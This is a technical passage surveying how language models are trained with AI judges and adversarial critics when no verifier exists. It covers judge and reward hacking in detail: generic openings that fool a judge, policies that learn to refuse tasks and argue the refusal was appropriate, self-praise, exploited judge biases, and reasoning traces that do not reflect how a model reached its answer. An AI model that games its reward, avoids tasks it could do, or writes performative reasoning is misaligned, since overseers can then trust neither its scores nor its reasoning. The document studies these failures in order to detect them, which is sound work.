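The judge is a 32-billion-parameter model that writes principles for the request, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. Jia and colleagues trained it on labelled preference pairs, rewarding it when it scored the preferred answer higher. The judge therefore had correct answers to train against, which the policy lacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the judge's first training examples, gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time, so they showed each pair in both orders.

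On an in-house set of writing requests, the base model scored 1.23. Training with this judge raised the score to 3.84, while GRPO with an ordinary reward model raised it to 2.83 and produced a model that had begun to write gibberish. Yet the ordinary reward model predicted preferences on creative writing more accurately than the judge, at 64.7% against 57.5%. A reward model's accuracy on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in training. The two runs differed in algorithm as well as judge, so the comparison doesn't show which difference prevented the gibberish.

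The advantage was smaller for a model that had already gone through SFT. Human evaluators compared 166 pairs of responses and preferred the one from pairwise training 28 times and the one from the ordinary reward model 18 times, with 120 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance. The main experiments compare different rewards but don't compare writing with and without thinking, so they can't show how much thinking contributes to the writing.

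### How QUEST arrived at its reward

A research report is harder to judge than a chat response because it is long and can be good in some respects and poor in others. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 35 billion parameters to search the web and write such reports, with a citation for each claim. Each question's rubric has four main headings: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. A language model writes specific criteria under each heading and sets their weights.

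In their first attempt, the judge marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing any other report. About half of all reports got a total close to the maximum, so the scores hardly separated good reports from bad ones. Xie and colleagues then had a teacher model write a report for each question and asked the judge to compare the policy's report with it, giving a win, a tie or a loss. The policy's reports were still clearly worse than the teacher's, so the judge gave a loss nearly every time. Both designs gave many rollouts the same reward, which left GRPO little to learn from.

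The design they settled on keeps the reference report but asks how close the policy came to it. The judge reads both reports together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted totals, J, lie between 0 and 1, and the policy's result is

score = J(policy) ÷ (J(policy) + J(reference))

A score of 0.5 means that the two reports are equally good. Since most scores fall just below that, the final step spreads them out:

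| Score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 |

Suppose the reference report gets 0.70 and three rollouts get 0.66, 0.63 and 0.56. The rollouts' scores are then 0.485, 0.474 and 0.444, and their rewards are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A judge limited to wins and losses would mark all three rollouts as losses.

Some of a report's quality can be checked more directly. Another model opens the cited pages and labels each citation as supported or unsupported, or as unknown if it can't tell. With s for the reward from the table and f for the supported share of the citations it could settle, the full reward is

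R = 0.75 × s + 0.25 × s × f

A report with s = 0.75 and f = 0.8 gets 0.71. Because f is multiplied by s, a report that fails the rubric gets no credit for its citations, however accurate they are. A developer training a model to write financial analysis could check quoted figures against a company's accounts in the same way.

Xie and colleagues also tried DPO, pairing reports according to their rubric scores, but training was unstable and brought no improvement. They suspect that small differences in rubric scores often didn't reflect real differences in quality. DPO treats the higher-scoring report as the winner however small the gap, while GRPO with graded rewards gives reports with similar scores similar advantages.

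SFT had made the 35B model's reports worse than the untrained model's, but reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. The final model scored 48.2% on DeepResearch Bench, slightly above the 47.0% of OpenAI's Deep Research system. However, the four headings of the training rubric come from that benchmark, so the model was trained on nearly the same criteria it was tested on. Most of the reinforcement learning tasks also had answers that a program could check. Scoring one rollout against its rubric took about four minutes on average and up to half an hour, and training had to continue before earlier rollouts had been scored.

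### Where the criteria come from

QUEST writes its criteria before the policy answers, so they can miss whatever turns out to distinguish two particular answers. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge write new criteria for every pair:

1. The judge lists the important differences between the two answers.
2. It writes weighted criteria that cover those differences, following a fixed set of guidelines called a meta-rubric.
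3. It compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better).
4. A program computes the weighted average.

If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the verdicts are +1, −1 and +2, the weighted average is (3 − 2 + 2) ÷ 6 = +0.5. Requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, are not part of the comparison, but they can add to the reward or disqualify an answer.

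A second model proposes edits to the meta-rubric, and a search keeps the versions that make the judge agree most often with about 2,000 human preference labels, so the judge itself needs no special training. Jia and colleagues report that training with this reward gave steady gains over training with an ordinary reward model. Anyone can read and correct the guidelines, which isn't possible with a reward model's parameters. But a judge that writes the criteria after reading both answers could choose ones that favour the answer it already prefers, which can't happen when the criteria are fixed.

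Demonstrations can also supply the criteria. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, have a language model pick out the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each. During training, a program compares the keywords in the policy's answer with those in the reference:

content reward = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer keyword list

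The program averages this over the key points. If the reference mentions revenue, margin, debt and forecast in that order, and the policy mentions revenue, debt and margin, the longest sequence they share has two keywords and the reward is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Short programs, also written by the language model, check the answer's length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores, and computing it during training doesn't require a judge.

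On Qwen2.5-7B, this reward averaged 39.8 over five benchmarks, compared with 38.5 for SFT on ten times as many examples, 37.3 for a reward model, 37.2 for a rubric judge, and 36.7 for RLPR's likelihood reward. Most of the lead over the reward model came from two benchmarks that test whether a model follows stated instructions, which is close to what the style programs check. The method in effect turns each demonstration into a rough verifier. An answer with the right keywords in the right order can still contain a bad argument, so the method suits factual explanations better than analysis.

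Some developers of large models apply firm checks before softer judgements. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, left preference rewards until the last stage. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent approach, used to train Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model from Ant Group's Inclusion AI, to write small web applications. Code in the wrong format or with source errors earns 0, code that would fail when run earns 0.1, and only working code gets a rubric score, between 0.2 and 1. The judge also identifies the code responsible for each failure, and in below-average rollouts those tokens get three times the usual weight. This partly solves a problem with GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same credit. After this training, the model's pass rate on a benchmark of such applications was 41.25%, 14.4 points higher than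 after SFT.

### Should the judge see the reasoning?

In TPO and in Bhaskar and colleagues' method, the judge reads only the response, so training reinforces bad reasoning if the response after it is good. A judge that also read the reasoning could penalise an invented fact or a step that doesn't follow, and distinguish between rollouts whose responses are equally good.

*Thinking LLMs* gives several reasons for hiding the thoughts from the judge. No available judge could evaluate them, and examples of human thought are hard to collect and might not suit a language model. The user receives the response, so it makes sense to reward that directly.

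Bhaskar and colleagues tested the alternative on Llama-3.1-8B by giving their reward model both the plan and the response. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4, below the 40.5 of the model trained without thinking. Their reward model had learned from preferences between finished responses, so it had little basis for judging a plan. A judge trained on reasoning, like R-AIRL's critic, might do better.

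Even with an accurate judge of reasoning, if tidy, confident traces receive higher rewards, the policy can learn to write them whether or not they reflect how it reaches its answers. The traces would then be less useful for finding out what the model is doing, which matters most on tasks where nobody can check the answer. Rewarding only the answer avoids this incentive. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

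Hiding the reasoning from the judge removes the direct incentive to make it look good, but training still influences it, because the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before a well-scored answer. A developer can still read the traces, and a separate judge can review a sample of them for invented facts and skipped steps, provided that its findings don't feed into the reward. Using those findings to choose between checkpoints would bring back some of the same pressure, since the developer would keep whichever model wrote the best-looking traces.

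## How training fails and how to notice

Without a verifier, a developer has to log more than the reward. In RLVR, the average reward is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, so the reward curve tracks accuracy on the training questions. A critic's reward doesn't reliably track accuracy, because the critic changes along with the policy. If both improve at the same pace, the policy's average reward stays flat. If the critic gets worse, the reward can rise while the answers stay the same. A fixed judge gives scores that are comparable from one step to the next, but they measure only the qualities that the judge scores highly.

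### What RARO loses without each of its parts

Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

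Each score has a sampling error of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two scores has an error of up to 2.7 points. Removing the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning lowers RARO's score by about twice that much, leaving it no better than SFT, which scored 35.7%. Removing the tie option or the shared model lowers the score by no more than the error, although Cai and colleagues call all five drops significant.

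The table probably understates the damage. Because a verifier chose the checkpoints, a run that later collapsed is still scored on its accuracy before the collapse.

### The critic stops discriminating

When RARO's critic doesn't do its own reasoning, it ends up calling every pair a tie, however different the answers are. The tie reward encourages this when the critic's guesses are right less than 55% of the time. Once every verdict is a tie, the policy stops learning.

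A collapse into ties is hard to see in the average rewards. Suppose a working critic prefers the policy's answer in 10% of comparisons, declares a tie in 70% and prefers the expert's answer in 20%. The policy's mean reward is then 0.52 and the critic's is about 0.59. After the collapse, the policy's mean reward rises to 0.60 and the critic's falls to 0.55. A developer who watched only the policy's reward might think the run was going well.

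A critic that declares many ties may still be working. In the complete version of RARO, ties settled at around 70% of verdicts after about 150 steps. Logging how often all 16 rollouts for a question get the same reward helps distinguish this from a collapse. If ties fell at random, all 16 would tie on only 0.3% of questions (0.7^16). If the critic tied on every rollout for 70% of the questions and on none for the rest, the overall share would be the same, but the policy would learn nothing from those 70%. A developer can also set aside about 100 pairs with an obvious difference in quality, such as an expert's answer and one from the untrained model, and have the critic judge them regularly in both orders. If the critic declares ties on those pairs too, it has stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

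Even the 70% probably includes many undeserved ties. The policy's final accuracy on the test questions was 41.3%. If its accuracy in training was similar and every correct answer produced a tie, then the remaining 29 points came from wrong answers, and about half of the wrong answers got a tie.

Letting the critic reason is the remedy with the best evidence, and it adds 5.4 points in the table. If the critic already reasons, a developer could lower its tie reward to 0.5, give its objective more weight or use a larger critic, but nobody seems to have tested these changes on a collapsed run. Reasoning is not always necessary, since RAL's critic scores answers without it. But RAL has no tie verdict, so even a slight preference reaches the policy as a slightly higher score.

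A critic's reasoning can also deteriorate during training. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine learning program would improve it, make no difference or make it worse. After SFT, a 9B critic that reasoned freely was right 54.6% of the time. GRPO then reduced its accuracy to 40.3%, as its analyses became shorter and it began to rely on superficial shortcuts. A second critic had to compare the two versions on a fixed list of criteria before giving its verdict, and GRPO raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7%. These critics learned from the results of running the programs, and no policy was being trained to fool them, so a fixed list may work less well in RARO. Trying one requires only a different prompt and some examples in the right format.

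The opposite problem is a critic that wins every time, because all 16 rollouts then earn zero and GRPO also has nothing to learn from. RAL skips updates when its critic is too accurate to prevent this. In GAD, the method for distilling chat models, Ye, Dong and colleagues first run SFT on the teacher's responses so that the critic's task isn't too easy at the start. A 7B student scored 49.7 without this step and 50.8 with it.

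### The policy returns to tricks the critic has forgotten

A critic that trains only on recent answers can forget how to catch an old exploit, and the policy can then return to it. In RARO without a replay buffer, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. The critic eventually defaulted to declaring ties, so the end of this run looks the same as the end of the run without critic reasoning. The two can be distinguished by checking the earlier part of the log for swings, which only forgetting produces. A more direct test is to have the current critic judge answers that the policy wrote 100, 200 and 300 steps earlier, and check whether it still catches the ones it caught then.

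RARO's remedy is a replay buffer of earlier answers. Fanconi and colleagues use a smaller buffer in R-AIRL, which holds only the 50 most recent batches. They also update the critic three times for every policy update and limit how large a reward can be. The limit made little difference in their tests. Accuracy on GSM8K varied between 52% and 58% across six settings, and having no limit did as well as any. They did not test training without the buffer, so the evidence for replay comes mainly from RARO's ablation. Replay also helps only with tricks the policy has already used, and the critic still has to learn to catch new ones.

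### The critic learns style instead of quality

A critic that only has to identify the expert's work can rely on style instead of quality. The policy then gets more reward by copying the expert's style, and both reward curves can look normal while this happens.

R-AIRL's remedy is to include both styles in both the positive and the negative examples. Fanconi and colleagues measured the effect on a 3B model's critic. When expert traces were the only positive examples and policy traces the only negative ones, the correlation between a trace's reward and its correctness was 0.18. Adding policy traces with matching answers to the positive examples raised it to 0.47, and also adding corrupted expert traces to the negative examples raised it to 0.54. With the full remedy, the reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

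The critic also ranked traces better with the full remedy. Given a correct and an incorrect trace, it scored the correct one higher 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the plain split. But its probabilities became less accurate, and the average calibration error rose from 8 to 31 points. A developer can use such a critic to compare traces, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a trace has a 90% chance of being correct.

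A program can't sort essays by answer, so only the corrupted expert text is available for them. Fanconi and colleagues added corruptions only after sorting the traces, so they did not test whether corruptions work alone. Giving the critic a description of each answer instead of the full text, as in VARL, also hides style. Damani and colleagues warn that the choice of features then strongly affects what the policy learns to match.

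Rephrasing a policy's answers can show, without a verifier, how much of its gain in reward came from wording. A language model rewrites a sample of the answers in neutral wording without changing their content, and the critic scores them again. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained on scores for its individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, so that share of the gain had come from wording rather than reasoning.

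### The reward rises but accuracy does not

In R-AIRL, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% on GSM8K with dense rewards, which score every token. It reached 70.1% with SFT and 85.8% with sparse rewards, which score only a trace's last token. Llama-3.1-8B also did worse with dense rewards than with sparse ones, at 64.6% against 80.6%, but Qwen3-4B lost less than a point.

Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring every token amplifies the critic's mistakes. The corrupted traces may make this worse. A corrupted trace is identical to the expert's up to the first change, so a dense critic is trained on the same opening tokens labelled as good in one trace and bad in the other. Its scores for those tokens can't distinguish the two traces, and averaging over the trace mixes them with the useful scores near the end.

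Using the dense critic to pick the best of 16 traces from the policy trained on its scores still raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. A critic can therefore rank traces better than chance and still give a harmful training signal, so a good result on a ranking test before training doesn't guarantee that training on the critic's scores will help.

The critic's accuracy can't replace a verifier, because a value near 50% can mean that training has succeeded or failed. In theory, accuracy should fall to 50% as the policy approaches the expert, since the critic can then only guess. But it also falls to 50% if the critic has stopped working or the policy exploits a flaw in it. Fanconi and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they also measured accuracy on held-out questions. They treat a critic accuracy near 50% as a good sign only when held-out accuracy rises.

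When the critic can no longer tell the policy's answers from the expert's, testing it on answers the policy wrote early in training helps find the cause. If it fails on those too, the problem is the critic. If it fails only on new answers, the policy has either improved or found an exploit. The logs can't distinguish these two cases, so people have to read the new answers.

Some problems are visible before training starts. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranks the student's initial answers by the teacher's score, divides them into ten equal groups and checks each group for correctness, length and repetition. In a setup that later collapsed, the teacher gave high scores to some rare, degenerate answers, which training then made common. Excluding those answers from the updates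 let the model recover, and starting from a student that had completed a warm-up stage avoided the collapse. The length and repetition checks need no answer key, so a developer can run them on any reward.

Accuracy can also fall when the reward is sound. On Countdown, the 3B model improved and then got worse during training with both RLVR and RARO. Cai and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the software that generates the rollouts and the software that trains on them, since the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. They did not confirm this, but the decline under RLVR shows that the critic was not the only possible cause. A short RLVR run on any part of the task that has a verifier is a good way to find out whether the reward caused the drop.

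### The policy exploits a fixed judge or reward model

When the judge is fixed, training keeps reinforcing any trick the policy finds for raising its score. The easiest trick to notice is writing longer responses. When Ye, Dong and colleagues trained a student against a frozen critic, it was soon writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no sign of this growth over thousands of steps when the critic kept training too. Even so, when choosing checkpoints, they excluded any with responses outside an acceptable length.

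How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether the policy can cause them. Suppose a judge approves a share f of bad answers and rejects a share g of good ones. A good answer then earns 1 − g on average and a bad one f, so the difference that drives learning is

1 − f − g

Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH500, so its approval rate was about 50 percentage points higher for right answers. If those mistakes were random, the policy would learn about half as fast but in the right direction. But if some opening phrase always won approval, a wrong answer with that phrase would earn a reward of 1, while a right answer without it would earn 0.84 on average, and the policy would do best by learning the phrase.

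Experiments in their survey fit this account. In one, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, generic openings could fool the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". In a third, ten copies of a policy trained against the same kind of judge with different random seeds, and five collapsed, mostly into empty answers. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

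In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on general requests. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge, whose preferences counted as correct. It labelled data for training smaller Qwen3 judges, which then supplied the rewards for three policies. Some of the smaller judges scored responses immediately, while others reasoned first.

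With the judges that did not reason, the training reward kept rising while the gold judge's score began to fall, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Neither larger judges nor criteria written by the gold judge prevented it. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's score rose too, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and argue that avoiding it was appropriate. GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, also scored these outputs highly. An 8B Llama model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons and ranked above several frontier models.

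A second judge is therefore not a sufficient check, even if it is much stronger than the one used in training. Liu and colleagues had already added an instruction to the judges' prompt against such outputs, after seeing similar behaviour in early experiments. Before they were used in training, the two kinds of small judge also agreed with the gold judge to a similar extent, so agreement didn't predict how differently the policies trained with them would behave.

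The evidence that judges favor a confident tone is less direct. The policies in this study benefited from praising their own responses, which suggests that judges can score a response higher because it claims to be good. A developer can test a judge for a bias toward confidence by rewriting answers to sound more or less certain, without changing their content, and comparing the scores.

The time available to catch an exploit varies. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in a judge. Policies found six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. An auditing agent given no information about the biases flagged all six affected runs. This is encouraging, although planted biases may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

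Several remedies make a judge harder to exploit:

- *Patching known weaknesses.* In another study from the survey, researchers fine-tuned a judge on the phrases that fooled it. The average number of wrongly approved answers during training fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses stopped. A new search still found phrases that fooled the patched judge between 9% and 31% of the time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes screening judges for such weaknesses before training.
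- *Adversarial training.* *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trains reward models to resist inputs designed to fool them. Policies trained with these models moved less far from their starting point, and a language model preferred their answers. Since that evaluator could have weaknesses of its own, some human comparisons would make the result more convincing.
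- *Updating the reward.* A developer can keep training the critic, or fit the reward model again with new labels on the policy's latest answers. GAD's results support the first option.

A KL penalty seems less dependable than these, since Liu and colleagues did not find that it improved their policies. A better judge can't fix incomplete criteria. In a medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a strong judge applied its rubric much more accurately than a weak one, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts.

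### Swings on poetry that no checker can explain

RARO's rewards were steady on Countdown and DeepMath, but on poetry they rose and fell repeatedly for both the 7B policy and its critic. GPT-5's scores for the validation poems also fluctuated but trended upward overall.

Cai and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is a problem seen in image generation, where a critic of this kind can rely too heavily on a temporary quirk of the other model's output, so the reward changes direction when the quirk disappears. The second is that several styles of poem may be equally good, and the critic may score one higher for a while and then another. The first would be a fault in training. The second would do little harm to quality, but users would get whichever style was scoring highest when training stopped.

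On a mathematics task, a verifier could show whether accuracy changed with the rewards. For the poems, GPT-5 was the only judge, and its judgments also determined the choice of checkpoint, so a peak in the validation score could reflect either better poems or a closer match to GPT-5's preferences.

Comparing checkpoints with each other would give more information. Readers could compare poems from steps 200, 300 and 400 in pairs, without knowing which step each came from. If later poems usually win, the model is improving despite the swings. If poems from step 300 beat those from 200 and poems from step 400 beat those from 300, but poems from step 200 beat those from 400, the model is going in circles. With about 100 comparisons per pair of checkpoints, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of five points, so only large differences would show. Saved critics can help choose which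 poems people read, since a poem that only the critic from the same phase prefers is a likely exploit.

This instability has no proven fix. Damani and colleagues say that engineering reduced the instability of their critic but did not eliminate it. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a system that accompanies musicians. Updating the critic counters reward hacking but also changes the reward during training, which makes learning less stable.

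### What to monitor

The figures in this table come from a few runs on small models, so they are starting points rather than thresholds. The row on held-out expert answers applies to DPO, where likelihood displacement is the main concern. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, as a sign that training is going well.

| Quantity to log | Healthy pattern | Warning sign | First thing to try |
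|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ties, overall and on pairs with an obvious difference | Levels off overall (about 70% on DeepMath) and stays low on obvious pairs | Approaches 100% on both | Let the critic reason before its verdict |
| Share of questions whose rollouts all get the same reward | Steady | Keeps rising | If all are losses, update the critic less often; with a judge, use finer scores, as QUEST did |
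| Critic's accuracy on the policy's old answers | Stays high | Falls or swings | Take more of the critic's training pairs from the replay buffer |
| Length of the critic's reasoning | Steady | Shrinks while its accuracy falls | Require a comparison on each criterion |
| Reward after neutral rephrasing | Nearly unchanged | Falls sharply | Add corrupted expert answers to the critic's negative examples |
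| Blind expert ratings of about 50 answers per checkpoint | Rise over the run | Stay flat or fall while the reward rises | Return to the last good checkpoint; make a dense reward sparse |
| Response length, repetition and empty answers | Change slowly | Jump within a few dozen steps | Read the highest-scoring answers, then update the critic or reward model on them |
| Log-probability of held-out expert answers | Steady or rising | Falls while the DPO loss improves | Add an SFT term for the preferred answer |
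| Gap between token probabilities in the sampling and training software | Small and steady | Grows as results get worse | Use the same numerical precision in both |
| Blind comparisons between checkpoints | Later ones usually win | Results go in circles | Stop, and let human readers choose the checkpoint |

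## Testing whether the model has learned to reason

A training run can look healthy throughout and still produce a model that has only learned to write like the experts. The tests below are in the order a developer would probably run them, starting with a practice task that has a verifier.

### Hide a verifier until training is over

The developer picks a task that has a verifier, trains the model without using the verifier, and then uses it to score the finished model. This test is realistic only if the developer also avoids using the verifier for earlier decisions, such as which demonstrations to keep, when to stop training and which checkpoint to use. Cai and colleagues used a verifier to choose their checkpoints, as did Fanconi and colleagues.

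A stricter test sets the rule for choosing a checkpoint before the verifier scores any of them. The rule could be to take the last checkpoint, or the one whose answers readers prefer without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. The verifier then scores every checkpoint. If the chosen one scores 50% and the best one 56%, choosing without a verifier has lowered the score by six points. The test set should be large enough to show such a gap. With DeepMath's 635 test problems, each score has a sampling error of about two points, and halving that would take four times as many problems.

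Success on a practice task shows that the training signal works on similar tasks. DeepMath is an easy test because each problem has a single short answer that the critic can match. Programming problems with hidden unit tests would be a closer substitute for someone who wants to train on analysts' reports, since two correct programs can look quite different. Accuracy also doesn't show how the model reached its answers. On Countdown, for example, SFT on bare answers raised accuracy a good deal without teaching the model to search.

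### Vary the reasoning budget

If a model's reasoning helps it, more room to reason should raise its accuracy. Cai and colleagues tested this on Countdown with the 1.5B model.

| Token limit | SFT | RARO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 40.7% | 33.1% |
| 512 | 40.7% | 40.9% |
| 1,024 | 40.7% | 51.2% |
| 2,048 | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| 4,096 | 40.7% | 61.3% |

The first four RARO scores appear to come from separate models, each trained with the token limit it was tested on. The last comes from the model trained with 2,048 tokens. The rise from 54.4% to 61.3% is the clearest evidence in the table because only the test limit changed between those two scores, and the gain is about three times its sampling error.

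With 256 tokens, RARO did worse than SFT, probably because many of its searches hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Some of the later rise may therefore come from more searches finishing. Reporting the share of rollouts that hit the limit would show how much of the rise this explains.

A rising curve also doesn't mean that the model searches well. Suppose a model tried random combinations and each had a 4% chance of making 24. It would solve 56% of puzzles in 20 attempts and 80% in 40. RARO's published search, which took 20 attempts, may not have been much better than random guessing. The curve does rule out the possibility that the model writes more without using what it writes.

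### Remove or alter the reasoning

Changing the trace tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. The simplest version replaces the trace with filler of the same length and measures how far accuracy falls. Changing a single step is more informative. Suppose a trace works out that three boxes of 12 eggs hold 36 eggs, and that 31 are left after five break. The developer changes 36 to 40, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. An answer of 35 means the model used the number in its trace. An answer of 31 is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the trace or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

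*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a useful control, which pairs the edit that should change the answer with a placebo edit that changes the wording but not the meaning. If the placebo changes answers just as often, the model is reacting to the disturbance itself. The protocol also includes problems that the model originally got wrong. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts individual steps on three benchmarks, follows the common practice of keeping only correctly answered problems. That selection can bias the result if the model relies on its trace more, or less, when it is right than when it is wrong.

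Another confound is an answer stated in the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to a corrupted trace depends largely on where the trace states the answer, and that models follow a stated answer even when their own correct working contradicts it. RARO's published Countdown trace ends with the final expression, which the model then repeats as its answer. Altering that line would probably change the answer even if the twenty attempts before it had no effect. The developer should delete any stated answer before testing the earlier steps.

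Recent results suggest that written reasoning often affects a model's answer but is an unreliable record of how the model reached it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and compared 30,000 of the resulting responses with 15,000 ordinary ones. It found that the hints influenced the answers but that the models generally did not acknowledge this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open models on seven benchmarks and found that the models had often settled on an answer well before the written reasoning ended.

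A developer can look for the same thing without a verifier by cutting traces short. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts traces at successive points and measures the model's confidence in its answer at each one. If the answer after a quarter of the trace is nearly always the final one, the rest of the trace contributes little to the answer.

Training experiments give stronger evidence that models can answer correctly without writing valid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on valid traces for grade-school mathematics gave invalid traces with 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems. Other models, trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems, never wrote a valid trace but correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. By contrast, Li and colleagues' student became less accurate than it was before training when trained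 on steps from other traces, though its tests were harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cautions that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. As *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues, a trace is weak evidence about the underlying computation when changing the trace barely affects the answer.

The same kind of test works on writing. RARO's published plan for a poem about a father leaving includes an object such as a suitcase, and the finished poem opens with the sound of one, although the request doesn't mention luggage. The developer could replace the suitcase in the plan with a train ticket, generate 50 poems from each version and count how many mention a ticket. Cai and colleagues report no test of this kind, so it is unclear how much the plans shape RARO's poems.

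### Let the critic choose among several answers

A critic can also be useful after training. Cai and colleagues have the policy write up to 16 answers to a question and enter them in a knockout tournament. The critic gives four verdicts on each pair of answers. The first answer advances if it wins at least three of them, and otherwise the second does. A tournament of 16 has 15 matches, so it takes 60 verdicts. Two ties also send the second answer through, so some matches depend only on the order of the answers.

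On DeepMath, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 57.8% with one answer to 61.2% with two, 63.4% with four, 65.3% with eight and 68.4% with 16. Cai and colleagues write that RLVR models improved at a similar rate with the same strategy, but the RLVR results in the table they cite used "oracle answers". In a second table, they report identical settings for both methods. The figures below include both versions.

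| DeepMath accuracy | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, one answer | 41.6% | 47.5% | 57.8% |
| RARO, tournament of 16 | 53.6% | 57.9% | 68.4% |
| RLVR, one answer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| RLVR, 16 answers, "identical" settings | 59.7% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| RLVR, 16 answers, oracle | 66.1% | 75.8% | 76.9% |

An oracle has access to the correct answer, so it succeeds whenever at least one of the 16 attempts is right. No method of choosing among those attempts can do better. The critic in RARO's tournament can eliminate the right answer in any round, so comparing the tournament with RLVR's oracle is unequal.

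The "identical" figures are a fairer comparison and support the claim of similar improvement at 3B, where RARO gained 10.4 points and RLVR gained 11.7. But the two RLVR rows are the same at 7B. A critic would have to choose perfectly to match the oracle, so one of the entries may be a mistake. RLVR also trains no critic, and Cai and colleagues do not specify which model judged its answers.

On Countdown, the critic could pick out correct arithmetic, and the tournament raised RARO from 54.4% to 75.0%, above the 71.0% that RLVR reached with the tournament. On poetry, the critic's choices did not improve the 7B model's win rate against the experts, as judged by GPT-5, which stayed at 25.0%. The model had some ability to judge answers before training, since a tournament also raised the untrained 7B model's score on DeepMath from 44.2% to 50.8%.

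Fanconi and colleagues tested R-AIRL's critic by having it score 16 traces and return the one with the highest average reward. Across three models, three datasets and three reward densities, the critic's choice beat a random one in 26 of the 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, on GSM8K with dense rewards. Gains on medical questions ranged from 0.1 to 5.8 points.

A random choice is an easy baseline, though. A developer whose answers are short could take a majority vote without any critic. On GSM8K, Fanconi and colleagues compared the two using answers from a 7B model trained with SFT:

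| Gain over a random choice | 2 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +0.3 | +15.6 |
| Highest reward (sparse critic) | +6.0 | +11.3 |
| Vote weighted by reward | +6.0 | +16.4 |

The critic is most useful when there are few samples to vote on. It should also be useful for essays, where voting is impossible because no two answers match, but the poetry results give little reason to expect a large gain. Good results from a tournament or reranking are evidence about the critic and do not show that the policy reasons.

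### Check whether the critic can find a mistake

A critic that scores each part of a trace should be able to show where the reasoning goes wrong. To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K traces and changed one number or arithmetic operator in each, leaving the final answer unchanged. They counted the error as located if the sharpest fall in the critic's reward came within seven tokens of it.

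The headline result is a hit rate of 86.1%, from a Llama critic that scored every 15th token, but with such wide intervals chance alone would have given about 56%. The dense version of the same critic gives more convincing evidence, because it came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Dense rewards were often poor for training, but they can still help a reviewer find a suspect step.

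The critic had trained on corrupted traces with the same kinds of error, which makes the test easier than real use. Fanconi and colleagues also show examples from unaltered traces, but these don't establish how often the method works. A developer should ask experts to mark the first mistake in perhaps 100 unaltered traces and check how often the critic's reward drops at that point.

### Compare the trained model with its starting point

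Training can raise a model's score by eliciting an ability it already had or by teaching it a new one. The usual way to tell these apart is to measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the starting model already solves a problem once in 100 attempts, training that makes it succeed every time has mainly made it more reliable.

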